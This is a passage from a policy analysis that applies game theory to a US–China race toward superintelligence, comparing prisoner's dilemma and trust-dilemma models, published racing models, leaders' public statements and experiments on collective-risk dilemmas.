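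An appeal to enlightened self-interest must therefore address what the decision-makers care about. Showing that restraint benefits Americans or the Chinese is not enough if their leaders judge outcomes by what would happen to the party or to themselves.

### "Better dead than Red" and Compton's answer

Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" means that death is preferable to communist rule, which puts r above 1. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret it more loosely, to mean that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

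Officials could tolerate such a risk without believing the slogan, because desperation about the race can have the same effect as indifference to catastrophe. In the simple version of the example, where winning brings no gain, a state accepts a risk of losing control of up to r times the chance that its rival will otherwise win. With r = 0.4, American leaders who were certain that China would win unless they built first would accept a risk of up to 40 per cent, even though they considered a Chinese victory less than half as bad as losing control.

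Hendrycks and colleagues compare several powers taking this gamble to "global Russian roulette". If two states each ran an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control, there would be a 19 per cent chance of at least one doing so. Each government might judge its own risk tolerable and ignore the other's.

Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view, preferring Nazi slavery to the risk of igniting the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, he told Robert Oppenheimer that the greatest acceptable risk was three in a million. Applying that limit to a 20 per cent chance of a rival's victory would give an r of 0.000015, which means treating the catastrophe as about 67,000 times as bad as the defeat.

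Compton's view shows that a person deeply involved in a weapons race can hold this ranking, but it is poor evidence of how a government would behave. His remark about the Nazis comes from a 1959 magazine article, long after the war. As a scientist, he would not have had to answer for his country's defeat. He also never had to act on his ranking, because the estimated danger was below his limit. And if his exchange with Oppenheimer took place after Germany's defeat, as Hendrycks and colleagues write, refraining would no longer have meant Nazi rule. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stay close to Compton's limit but expect that the pursuit of dominance may override caution.

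### What Trump and Xi have said

In public, Donald Trump has put winning first. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September 2026, just after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower progress, he said that he worried about ceding America's edge over China and that winning would help to address the risks of AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that the next day he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and called warnings about AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also argued that AI and data centres could drive more economic development than oil or gold, and warned against killing "the Golden Goose".

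He sounded more cautious in November, when he spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as calling superintelligence "almost completely good" but with "bad elements" that required careful management. In the same speech he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, as his administration prefers to do, so he was not necessarily talking about systems that could escape human control.

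These statements are good evidence that Trump publicly values victory and the wealth he expects from AI, but they are little evidence about r, because they do not compare a Chinese victory with loss of control. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax will race however bad he thinks the catastrophe would be. If he put the risk of losing control at one in a thousand and kept the example's other figures, he would build at any r above 0.005. Trump also claims that winning helps to address the risks, which implies that he does not have to choose between the two. A president who came to believe the warnings might have Compton's preferences or the opposite ones.

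Xi Jinping's statements come closer to supporting the argument for cooperation. In July he asked an AI conference in Shanghai how people are to "get along with thinking machines" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for laws, early-warning mechanisms and emergency-response systems to keep AI from operating beyond human control, and compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider, according to Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). In November he told Trump that their countries should coordinate to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

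Xi did not say what China would give up for this. In the Shanghai speech he also promoted AI as an engine of growth and criticised the overuse of national security arguments, while Washington was restricting exports of advanced chips to China. An analyst quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) says the United States clearly leads in those chips and in the most expensive model development. A country that is behind can benefit from rules that restrain the leader even if it does not particularly fear losing control. Xi's formula also did not rule out a Chinese victory, since a superintelligence that fully obeyed Beijing would be under human control.

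Some argue that the Chinese Communist Party has the most to fear from losing control of AI because its rule is built on control. The Party commands the army and tolerates no independent centre of political power. An AI system it could not direct would be such a centre. Democratic governments, by contrast, are used to courts, newspapers and companies they do not command. On this view, the Party has a strong reason to be careful with AI inside China.

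The Party's attachment to control doesn't imply that it would rather lose the race than lose control of AI, because the attachment makes both outcomes worse. A Party that cannot tolerate a rival source of power at home would hardly find American domination easier to bear. So r, which compares the two outcomes, may not change. The Party might also value victory more than a democratic government would, because an obedient superintelligence could help it watch and govern its population. Its attachment to control could make Chinese leaders cautious about deploying a system they did not understand and also unwilling to let the United States have one first.

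Both leaders also have reasons to hide their preferences. In the game of Chicken, a driver who admits he would rather swerve than crash encourages the other to drive straight on. Similarly, a president who announced that he would accept defeat to avoid losing control might encourage his rival to press ahead, so a leader who would give way has reason to talk as if only winning mattered. A leader who intends to race also has reason to mislead, by praising restraint while he catches up. Public statements are therefore weakest as evidence of whether a leader would rather lose the race than lose control.

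### What their choices suggest

Choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence, but so far they are hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has allowed the American chip designer Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought defeat was as bad as extinction would probably not help its rival this way. But the decision doesn't show that Washington fears loss of control, since it may have wanted the sales or doubted that superintelligence was near. In early 2025 the administration also set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of the government's AI staff and some people who worked on safety. This suggests that AI safety was a low priority, although the dismissals were not aimed at AI.

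Rendall and colleagues also find that China's public behavior is not obviously that of a state trying to reach superintelligence first. If Chinese leaders had seen a chance of decisive advantage and passed it up for fear of losing control, this would be strong evidence that they would rather lose the race than lose control, as the argument requires. But they may instead consider such an advantage unlikely, lack the chips to pursue it, or be working in secret.

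The Cuban missile crisis offers evidence from a decision with much higher stakes. In October 1962, after the Soviet Union had begun installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded their removal. He afterwards put the chance of war at "1 in 3 to even", as quoted in AI Frontiers. His aide Theodore Sorensen reported the estimate, which hindsight may have coloured. Even if the true odds were much lower, Kennedy knowingly ran a serious risk of disaster for his own country as well as the Soviet Union.

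Kennedy accepted a one-in-three chance of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, although leaving them there would not have put the United States at Moscow's mercy. If giving way had carried no danger of war, accepting those odds would have meant that he thought the missiles were at least a third as bad as nuclear war. He more likely expected that weakness in Cuba would lead to a more dangerous confrontation later, perhaps over Berlin. Leaders in an AI race could reason the same way and accept a large risk now because they expect a worse one if they fall behind.

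Leaders have also accepted a rival's gain to avoid a dangerous confrontation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose a blockade over an immediate air strike, and the crisis ended when Moscow withdrew its missiles in return for American concessions. Kennedy could run a high risk for several days because he and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could still draw back. A leader who authorised a superintelligence might be unable to draw back once the system had escaped.

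## When restraint pays each side

Whether a government should hold back depends on what its rival does and on how it ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists study such situations by assigning each side a payoff for every outcome, a number that represents how much that side values it. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

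### Two games that differ in one number

In both tables below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by showing restraint too. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 10 each. Promises don't help, because each side does better by breaking its promise even if it is certain the other will keep its own.

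The second game is a trust dilemma. The only difference is that a state that races alone gets 2 instead of 12.

| Trust dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now a state that expects its rival to show restraint does better by doing the same, because it gets 10 instead of 2. This makes joint restraint an equilibrium, but joint racing remains one too, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing. Two governments could therefore race purely out of fear of each other, even though neither wanted anything that racing could bring.

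The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when racing alone is worse for a state than joint restraint. A high enough chance of losing control, or a serious risk of provoking a war, would make racing alone worse. Which game states face also depends on how much they value victory. If states put their survival first, as Katzke and Futerman assume, the trust dilemma follows almost directly, because a state that is secure under joint restraint has little to gain from winning. A government that hoped to dominate the world, or to grow very rich, might still be in the prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the general point that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

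### How sure each side must be

The second table uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers but changes two cells. In their version, a state that cooperates while the other defects gets 2, and the defector gets 0. Cooperation would then be better whatever the other side did, so neither state would need to trust the other. This contradicts their definition, in which a state does better to defect if its rival defects. The 2 and the 0 appear to have been swapped, so the table above switches them back.

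With the corrected numbers, let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraining is worth 10q. Racing is worth 2q + 1 × (1 − q), or q + 1. Restraint is the better choice when

10q > q + 1

so q must be greater than 1/9. A state that thought its rival had only a 12 per cent chance of keeping the agreement should still keep it. If that were realistic, Katzke and Futerman would be right that verification "could be far from perfect".

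But in this table a state that restrains alone is only one point worse off than a state in an all-out race, whereas the two authors treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If the lone restrainer gets −10 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when q is above 11/19, or about 58 per cent. At −100, q must be above about 93 per cent.

Two quantities determine the result. Let G be what a state gains by restraining if its rival restrains too, and F what it loses by restraining if its rival races. Restraint pays when

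q > F / (F + G)

In the corrected table, G is 10 − 2 = 8 and F is 1 − 0 = 1, so the required probability is 1/9. Under this formula, Katzke and Futerman's claim that each side needs less certainty when the race is worse does not hold in general. Suppose joint racing is worth −50 and lone restraint −60, with the other numbers unchanged. The gap between the two joint outcomes grows from 9 to 60, but F also grows from 1 to 10, and the required probability rises from 1/9 to 5/9.

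The claim that restraint benefits each side is sounder if loss of control is the main danger. A state that holds back while its rival loses control of a superintelligence suffers much the same fate as it would have in a race, so it gives up little by holding back. If the main danger is domination by a rival that keeps control, a state that holds back alone loses a great deal. The argument for restraint relies on both dangers, but the first lowers how confident a state must be that its rival will also hold back, while the second raises it.

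Verification can reduce the loss from restraining alone by catching a cheat early. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of discovering a secret project in time for the other state to start racing on equal terms. The lone restrainer then usually gets 1 instead of −10, and the required confidence drops from 58 to about 22 per cent. When lone restraint is worth −100, the same inspectors reduce it only from 93 to 72 per cent, and they would need to catch about 98 per cent of cheats to bring it near 20. Imperfect verification can therefore be enough when defeat would be bad but tolerable, but it has to be very good when defeat would be ruinous. In both cases, inspectors have to catch the cheat before it gains a useful lead.

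### Teams, enmity and information

In the tables, each state either restrains or races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models degrees of caution. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

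Suppose that two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, that capability varies evenly between 0 and 1, and that enmity is at its maximum. Each team has an even chance of winning if both choose the same safety level. A team that cuts safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01 but lowers the chance that its victory would be safe by 0.01. The gain and the loss balance when safety is 1/2, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

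With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so each has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. The equilibrium safety level falls to 1/5, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety, because losing to the other team now brings half the value of winning, which is enough to remove the incentive to skimp on safety. The danger also shrinks if capability varies more widely, because skill then decides the race more often than risk-taking does.

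Surprisingly, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own capability and their rivals'. When two teams know both capabilities exactly, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because the laggard will otherwise cut its own safety and overtake. At maximum enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is about 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's.

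Openness could increase the danger even when governments intend it to build trust. In a trust dilemma, a state needs to know whether its rival is keeping the agreement. But inspections that also reveal how advanced the rival's work is could show two governments that they are almost level, which is the most dangerous position in this model. Inspectors might do better to count chips or check that a data centre is idle than to study what a rival's best system can do.

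Armstrong and his co-authors assign a value of 0 to both a disaster and losing to the most hated rival, so a disaster never counts as worse than that loss. This makes racing look more reasonable than it would to a leader who feared loss of control more than defeat.

### RAND's two models

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, the American research organisation. In a 2025 RAND paper, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply it to AI. They find that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game with the structure of a trust dilemma.

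Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first gets A and the other gets B, a smaller benefit from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost c on both, to represent accidents, misuse, war and loss of control. The payoffs for one country are:

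| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also lowers that payoff by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, while joint caution becomes an equilibrium if c is larger.

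If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, before subtracting the cost of accelerating. With a cost of 1, a country facing a cautious rival gets 7.8 by accelerating and 7 by being cautious, so it accelerates. With a cost of 3, it gets only 5.8 by accelerating, so a country that trusts its rival to be cautious stays at the baseline.

The confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back equals the gain from accelerating divided by the cost, here 1.8 ÷ 3, or 60 per cent. If the cost were 18, 10 per cent would be enough. In this model, a worse catastrophe does make trust easier, as Katzke and Futerman claim, because the cost falls equally on both countries once either accelerates. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates therefore gives up only the better chance of coming first that it would have had by accelerating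 too.

Under the same assumption, a country never gains by holding back while its rival accelerates. Holding back alone does not reduce the danger at all, and Abraham and colleagues count the full loss even if the cautious country comes first. If the loss instead arose only when a country that had accelerated came first, a country in the example would do better to hold back alone once c exceeded 9, because it would have a one-in-five chance of coming first and preventing the catastrophe.

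Abraham and colleagues also consider Chicken, a game in which each country wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. In their model, Chicken requires conditions that they think are unrealistic, including that the cautious country is more likely to come first. It would arise more easily if two reckless projects were much more dangerous than one. If the shared cost tripled when both countries accelerated, the example would become Chicken for values of c between 0.9 and 1.8. Abraham and colleagues list a cost that depends on how many countries accelerate as a possible extension of their work.

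In the model, the cautious option is to develop AGI more slowly, and one country always builds it in the end. The result therefore applies more directly to an agreement on safety standards than to a moratorium.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the uncooperative choice is to sabotage the rival. The United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but when the basic game is played once, each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In both RAND papers, then, shared danger can make cooperation rational, but Root starts from a more hostile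 relationship, in which states have to stop damaging each other's projects as well as limit their own.

### A reply to the arms-race argument

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, responds to two people who think an agreement is hopeless. Aschenbrenner argued that any arms control would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break the agreement and reach superintelligence first. Hunter Ash argued that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, while building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. On this view, a state that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has won, and the danger of catastrophe would have to be "well north of 50%" before holding back made sense.

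The post accepts that building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that alone has them can exploit one that does not. Using them is a trust dilemma if both states can retaliate. Neither wants to strike a rival that is holding back, but each would rather strike first than be struck, since a first strike might destroy some of the enemy's weapons. The post argues that building superintelligence resembles this trust dilemma.

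The argument uses three numbers. Let V be the value of winning safely, D the size of the loss if control fails, and p the probability that the winner loses control. Nothing happens if neither side builds, so joint restraint is worth 0. A state that builds alone gets

(1 − p)V − pD

If this is positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, the game is a trust dilemma. The change comes at

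p = V / (V + D)

If loss of control is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, as Ash suggests. It falls to 10 per cent if loss of control is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The author notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible, judging by the views of those who run the leading companies.

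The badness of losing does not appear in the formula. The post draws the correct conclusion that fear of defeat cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear still affects how much trust a state needs. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and on that assumption restraint pays only if the rival restrains with probability greater than

(1 − p)V / (pD)

At the threshold this equals 1, so a leader who puts the danger at exactly 10 per cent and thinks loss of control nine times as bad as victory is good would have to be certain of the rival's restraint, and even then would be indifferent between restraining and racing. At a danger of 20 per cent, 44 per cent confidence would be enough. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the leader would need about 71 per cent confidence at that same level of danger. Ash's worry is therefore a reason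 to demand better verification, but it does not rule out a lasting agreement.

The post also assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one. If it can't, the loser's project could still cause a catastrophe after the winner has built its own system safely. States would then have stronger reasons to prevent both projects, and if the danger were high enough, a state might prefer not to build superintelligence regardless of what its rival did.

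### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

Roussel and colleagues combine several of these ideas. Like Armstrong and his co-authors, they let a careful state win and tie the danger to the winner's safety level. Unlike Armstrong's group, they allow loss of control to be worse than defeat. Each state either races or pauses. Pausing is completely safe, while racing has a safety level s of 0.85, which means a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

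A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W = 1, the winner takes everything and defeat is worth 0. Loss of control is worth −C to each state, where C is measured in units of a safe victory.

When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, Δ (delta) is the size of the lead and σ (sigma) measures how loosely capability decides the winner. With no lead (Δ = 0), each state has an even chance of winning. A state that races against one that pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. At σ = 0.2, B is 0.75 and e^B is about 2.12, so the racing state's chance rises from 50 to about 68 per cent and the pausing state's falls to about 32.

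These figures are enough to find the first threshold when the states are level and W = 1. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses expects 0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15C), since it wins 67.9 per cent of the time and then either keeps control or loses it. Pausing is better when

0.5 > 0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

which gives C > 0.76. Above that value, joint restraint is stable.

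If the rival races, a state that pauses either wins safely or faces the rival's 15 per cent risk, so it expects 0.321 − 0.679 × 0.15C. If it races too, it expects 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is better when C is above about 2.16, because the state then fears losing control enough to hold back even though its rival does not.

Let P now stand for a state's own chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The general conditions for pausing are:

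- If the rival pauses: C > W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1
- If the rival races: C > sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

The table applies them to several cases.

| State's position | Pausing pays if the rival pauses, when C exceeds | Pausing pays even if the rival races, when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Level, σ = 0.2, W = 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Level, σ = 0.1, W = 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Level, σ = 0.1, W = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
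| Leader by 0.2, σ = 0.2, W = 1 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Laggard by 0.2, σ = 0.2, W = 1 | 1.57 | 3.63 |

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to distinguish four worlds. In Preemption, C is low and both states race. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. For level states at σ = 0.2, Preemption occurs when C is below 0.76, Trust when C is between 0.76 and 2.16, and Safe Harmony when C is above 2.16.

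Within the Trust world, the confidence a state needs falls quickly as C rises. At C = 1, it must be about 70 per cent sure that its rival will pause, but at C = 2 about 6 per cent is enough. If leaders came to see loss of control as moderately worse, that could therefore help an agreement as much as a large improvement in inspections.

The fourth world, Subversion, requires a leader and a laggard. With a lead of 0.2 and C = 1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to spoil its victory. The laggard races even if the leader pauses, since racing is its best chance of catching up. If C rises above 1.57, the laggard will pause as long as the leader does, and because the leader always pauses, joint restraint becomes the only equilibrium. If C falls below 0.70, the leader responds to the laggard's racing by racing too, which returns both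 to Preemption.

This result suggests that if the United States is ahead, China would be harder to satisfy. Negotiators would have to reduce what China loses by staying behind, perhaps by sharing some benefits of AI, which would lower W. In the level case at σ = 0.1, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.59 to 0.81.

### Where the model is weakest

In this model, a "pause" means very careful development rather than a moratorium in the usual sense. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, even when both pause, so one of them still builds superintelligence and does so safely. Joint restraint is therefore worth 0.5 to each state.

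The difference matters most when only one state holds back. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a leader that pauses while the laggard races still wins 56 per cent of the time, and its pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6.6 per cent. If pausing meant stopping work, the laggard would presumably win and the risk would stay at 15 per cent. The leader would give up its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it would do better to race however large C was. Safe Harmony and Subversion would disappear, leaving only the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma.

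A real halt would also change the value of joint restraint. Suppose that each government values the world without superintelligence at M, on a scale where defeat is 0 and victory is 1, and that a state that cheated alone would be sure to win. Its expected payoff from cheating would be 0.85 − 0.15C. With M at 0.5, the halt would be stable only if C exceeded 2.33, about three times the original threshold. With M at 0.2, C would have to exceed 4.33. A government content with the present world, with M at 0.9, would keep to the halt at any C above zero. The case for a real halt therefore depends heavily on how satisfied each government is with the present world, which the original formula leaves out.

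Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their equations don't represent it that way, because one state always wins. A larger σ makes pausing more attractive because it brings the odds closer to even, which makes racing less useful as a way to get ahead. If there were instead an even chance that nobody could ever build superintelligence, and racing and pausing had the same payoff in that event, the difference between the two choices would always be halved, but the better choice and every threshold would stay the same. Such doubt about feasibility would favour restraint only if racing was costly in itself, for example because it diverted money from other projects.

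Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses investment theory, which normally predicts that investors will wait when prospects are very uncertain. The United States and China are instead accelerating, while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this by treating the race as a preemption game, in which each side wants to move before the other.

The 15 per cent risk is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues defend it with surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. But those researchers were judging how advanced AI would turn out in general, whereas the model's figure should cover only the risk that a state takes on by racing and would avoid by pausing.

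In the equations, s also sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. If the danger falls to 5 per cent, the speed gained falls too, and the thresholds for level states at σ = 0.2 move only to 1.21 and 1.70. If racing still gave the original boost in speed but carried a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds would rise to 4.28 and 9.61. At a 30 per cent risk with the same boost, a state would pause alongside a pausing rival at any C above zero, and would pause alone once C passed 0.30. Two governments with identical fears of defeat and catastrophe could therefore face different games simply because one trusted its engineers more than the other did.

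## Disagreement and uncertainty about the danger

Two governments can face the same danger and disagree about how large it is. Roussel and colleagues do not model this disagreement. They give both states the same value for C, the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely, and suggest differing beliefs as a topic for later work. Their thresholds still show how much such differences matter.

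When two states are level in the race, with σ = 0.2 and W = 1 as in the earlier examples, a state that puts C below 0.76 races even if its rival pauses. Suppose that losing control would be disastrous for both, but Beijing puts C at 1 and Washington puts it at 0.5. Washington races. Beijing would pause if Washington did, but it would pause alone only if it put C above 2.16, so it races too. Both governments have an interest in restraint, but neither pauses because Washington underestimates the harm from losing control.

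The outcome can be just as bad if both states see the danger. Suppose both put C at 1, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other puts it at only 0.5. At C = 1, a state needs to be about 70 per cent sure that its rival will pause. Neither can be more than 50 per cent sure, so both race. More research on the dangers of AI would not help them much, because each already fears AI enough to pause but doesn't know whether the other does.

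Two states may still race even if one privately learns that the other fears the danger. If Beijing's spies report that Washington is frightened, but Washington does not know that Beijing has learned this, Washington may still expect Beijing to race out of suspicion, and so may race too.

### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement can cause harm even among actors who are honest and want the best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a step that would affect several actors and that any one of them can take. Each actor judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate its value, and the step happens if even one of them takes it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic actor.

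For example, five governments might agree that building a superintelligence is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 10 per cent. Their experts put the chance at 30, 25, 20, 12 and 4 per cent. Four of the governments hold back, but the fifth builds one, even though the average estimate is about 18 per cent.

If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the probability that at least one will take it is

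1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 10 per cent, this comes to 19 per cent for two actors, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten. The curse is fairly mild if only Washington and Beijing can build a superintelligence, and much worse if every leading company can decide for itself. The formula assumes that the actors' mistakes are independent. Governments that rely on the same research will tend to be right or wrong together, which weakens the curse but makes a shared mistake more likely.

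Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the only actor who wants to go ahead should treat the others' restraint as evidence against its own estimate. In one version of their model, an actor should go ahead when its estimate of the value exceeds zero if no other actors are involved, 0.54 if there are two actors, and 1 if there are four. This advice is for actors who care about the common good. A state that expects to keep the benefits for itself has a further reason to go ahead, and it may think its rival is holding back only because it lacks chips.

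The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, so one government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could block a moratorium that all the others want. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a single state can also benefit everyone on its own by solving alignment and sharing the solution.

A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support their principle of deferring to the group. The objection is fair for most inventions, because people can usually correct a bad one, but it is weaker for a step that might end in human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct or record the mistake.

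### Experiments on avoiding a shared loss

Economists and biologists have tested how groups behave when everyone wants to avoid the same loss. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with 30 groups of six students, each of whom received €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If the group fell short, its members had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the group, of losing all their remaining money.

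Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept the remaining €20 if the group succeeded. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed kept, on average, €4 at the 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Paying made clear financial sense only at the highest risk, where half the groups still narrowly failed.

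Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied another kind of uncertainty. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

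| Source of uncertainty | Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Average bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of loss | 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it by removing each student's incentive to contribute. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who buys only 14 saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and every chip also pays each student 5 cents, so the buyer gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. The ten students together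 gain €2 from it, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

When students knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than their pledge.

Better information helps only if it is very precise. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would fail once uncertainty passed a certain point. With the payoffs above, an extra chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer if the threshold lies within a range of ten chips, but only €0.80 if the range is 20 chips. The results fit the prediction. Four of ten groups avoided the loss when the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, and none did when it could be anywhere from 140 to 160.

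Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, found a weaker effect when groups of six played over ten rounds and could see each other's contributions. Nine of ten groups collected $120 when they knew this was the threshold. Only three did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $84–156, four of ten groups reached $120, and when it narrowed the range to $108–132, seven of ten did. With so few groups, even the increase from three to seven could be due to chance.

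For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which people could no longer control a system, and nobody knows where it lies. If the experiments are a guide, governments could agree that crossing it would be catastrophic and still do too little to avoid it. The Hugging Face intrusion was a warning, but it did little to narrow the range of places where the threshold might lie.

Students playing for small sums are a poor model for governments. The students knew the exact odds, whereas governments would disagree about them, and they gained nothing from another player's loss. They also could not sign a binding treaty or punish anyone who broke a promise. Two great powers might do better than ten students because each would receive a larger share of the benefit of its own restraint. But in these games, one player can make up for another's failure to contribute, whereas one state could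 cross the AI threshold alone, however careful its rival was. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how Washington and Beijing would fare. The finding about incentives applies better to governments because it follows from the payoffs. If nobody knows where the danger begins, each further bit of restraint reduces the risk only slightly.

### Chinese writing on loss of control

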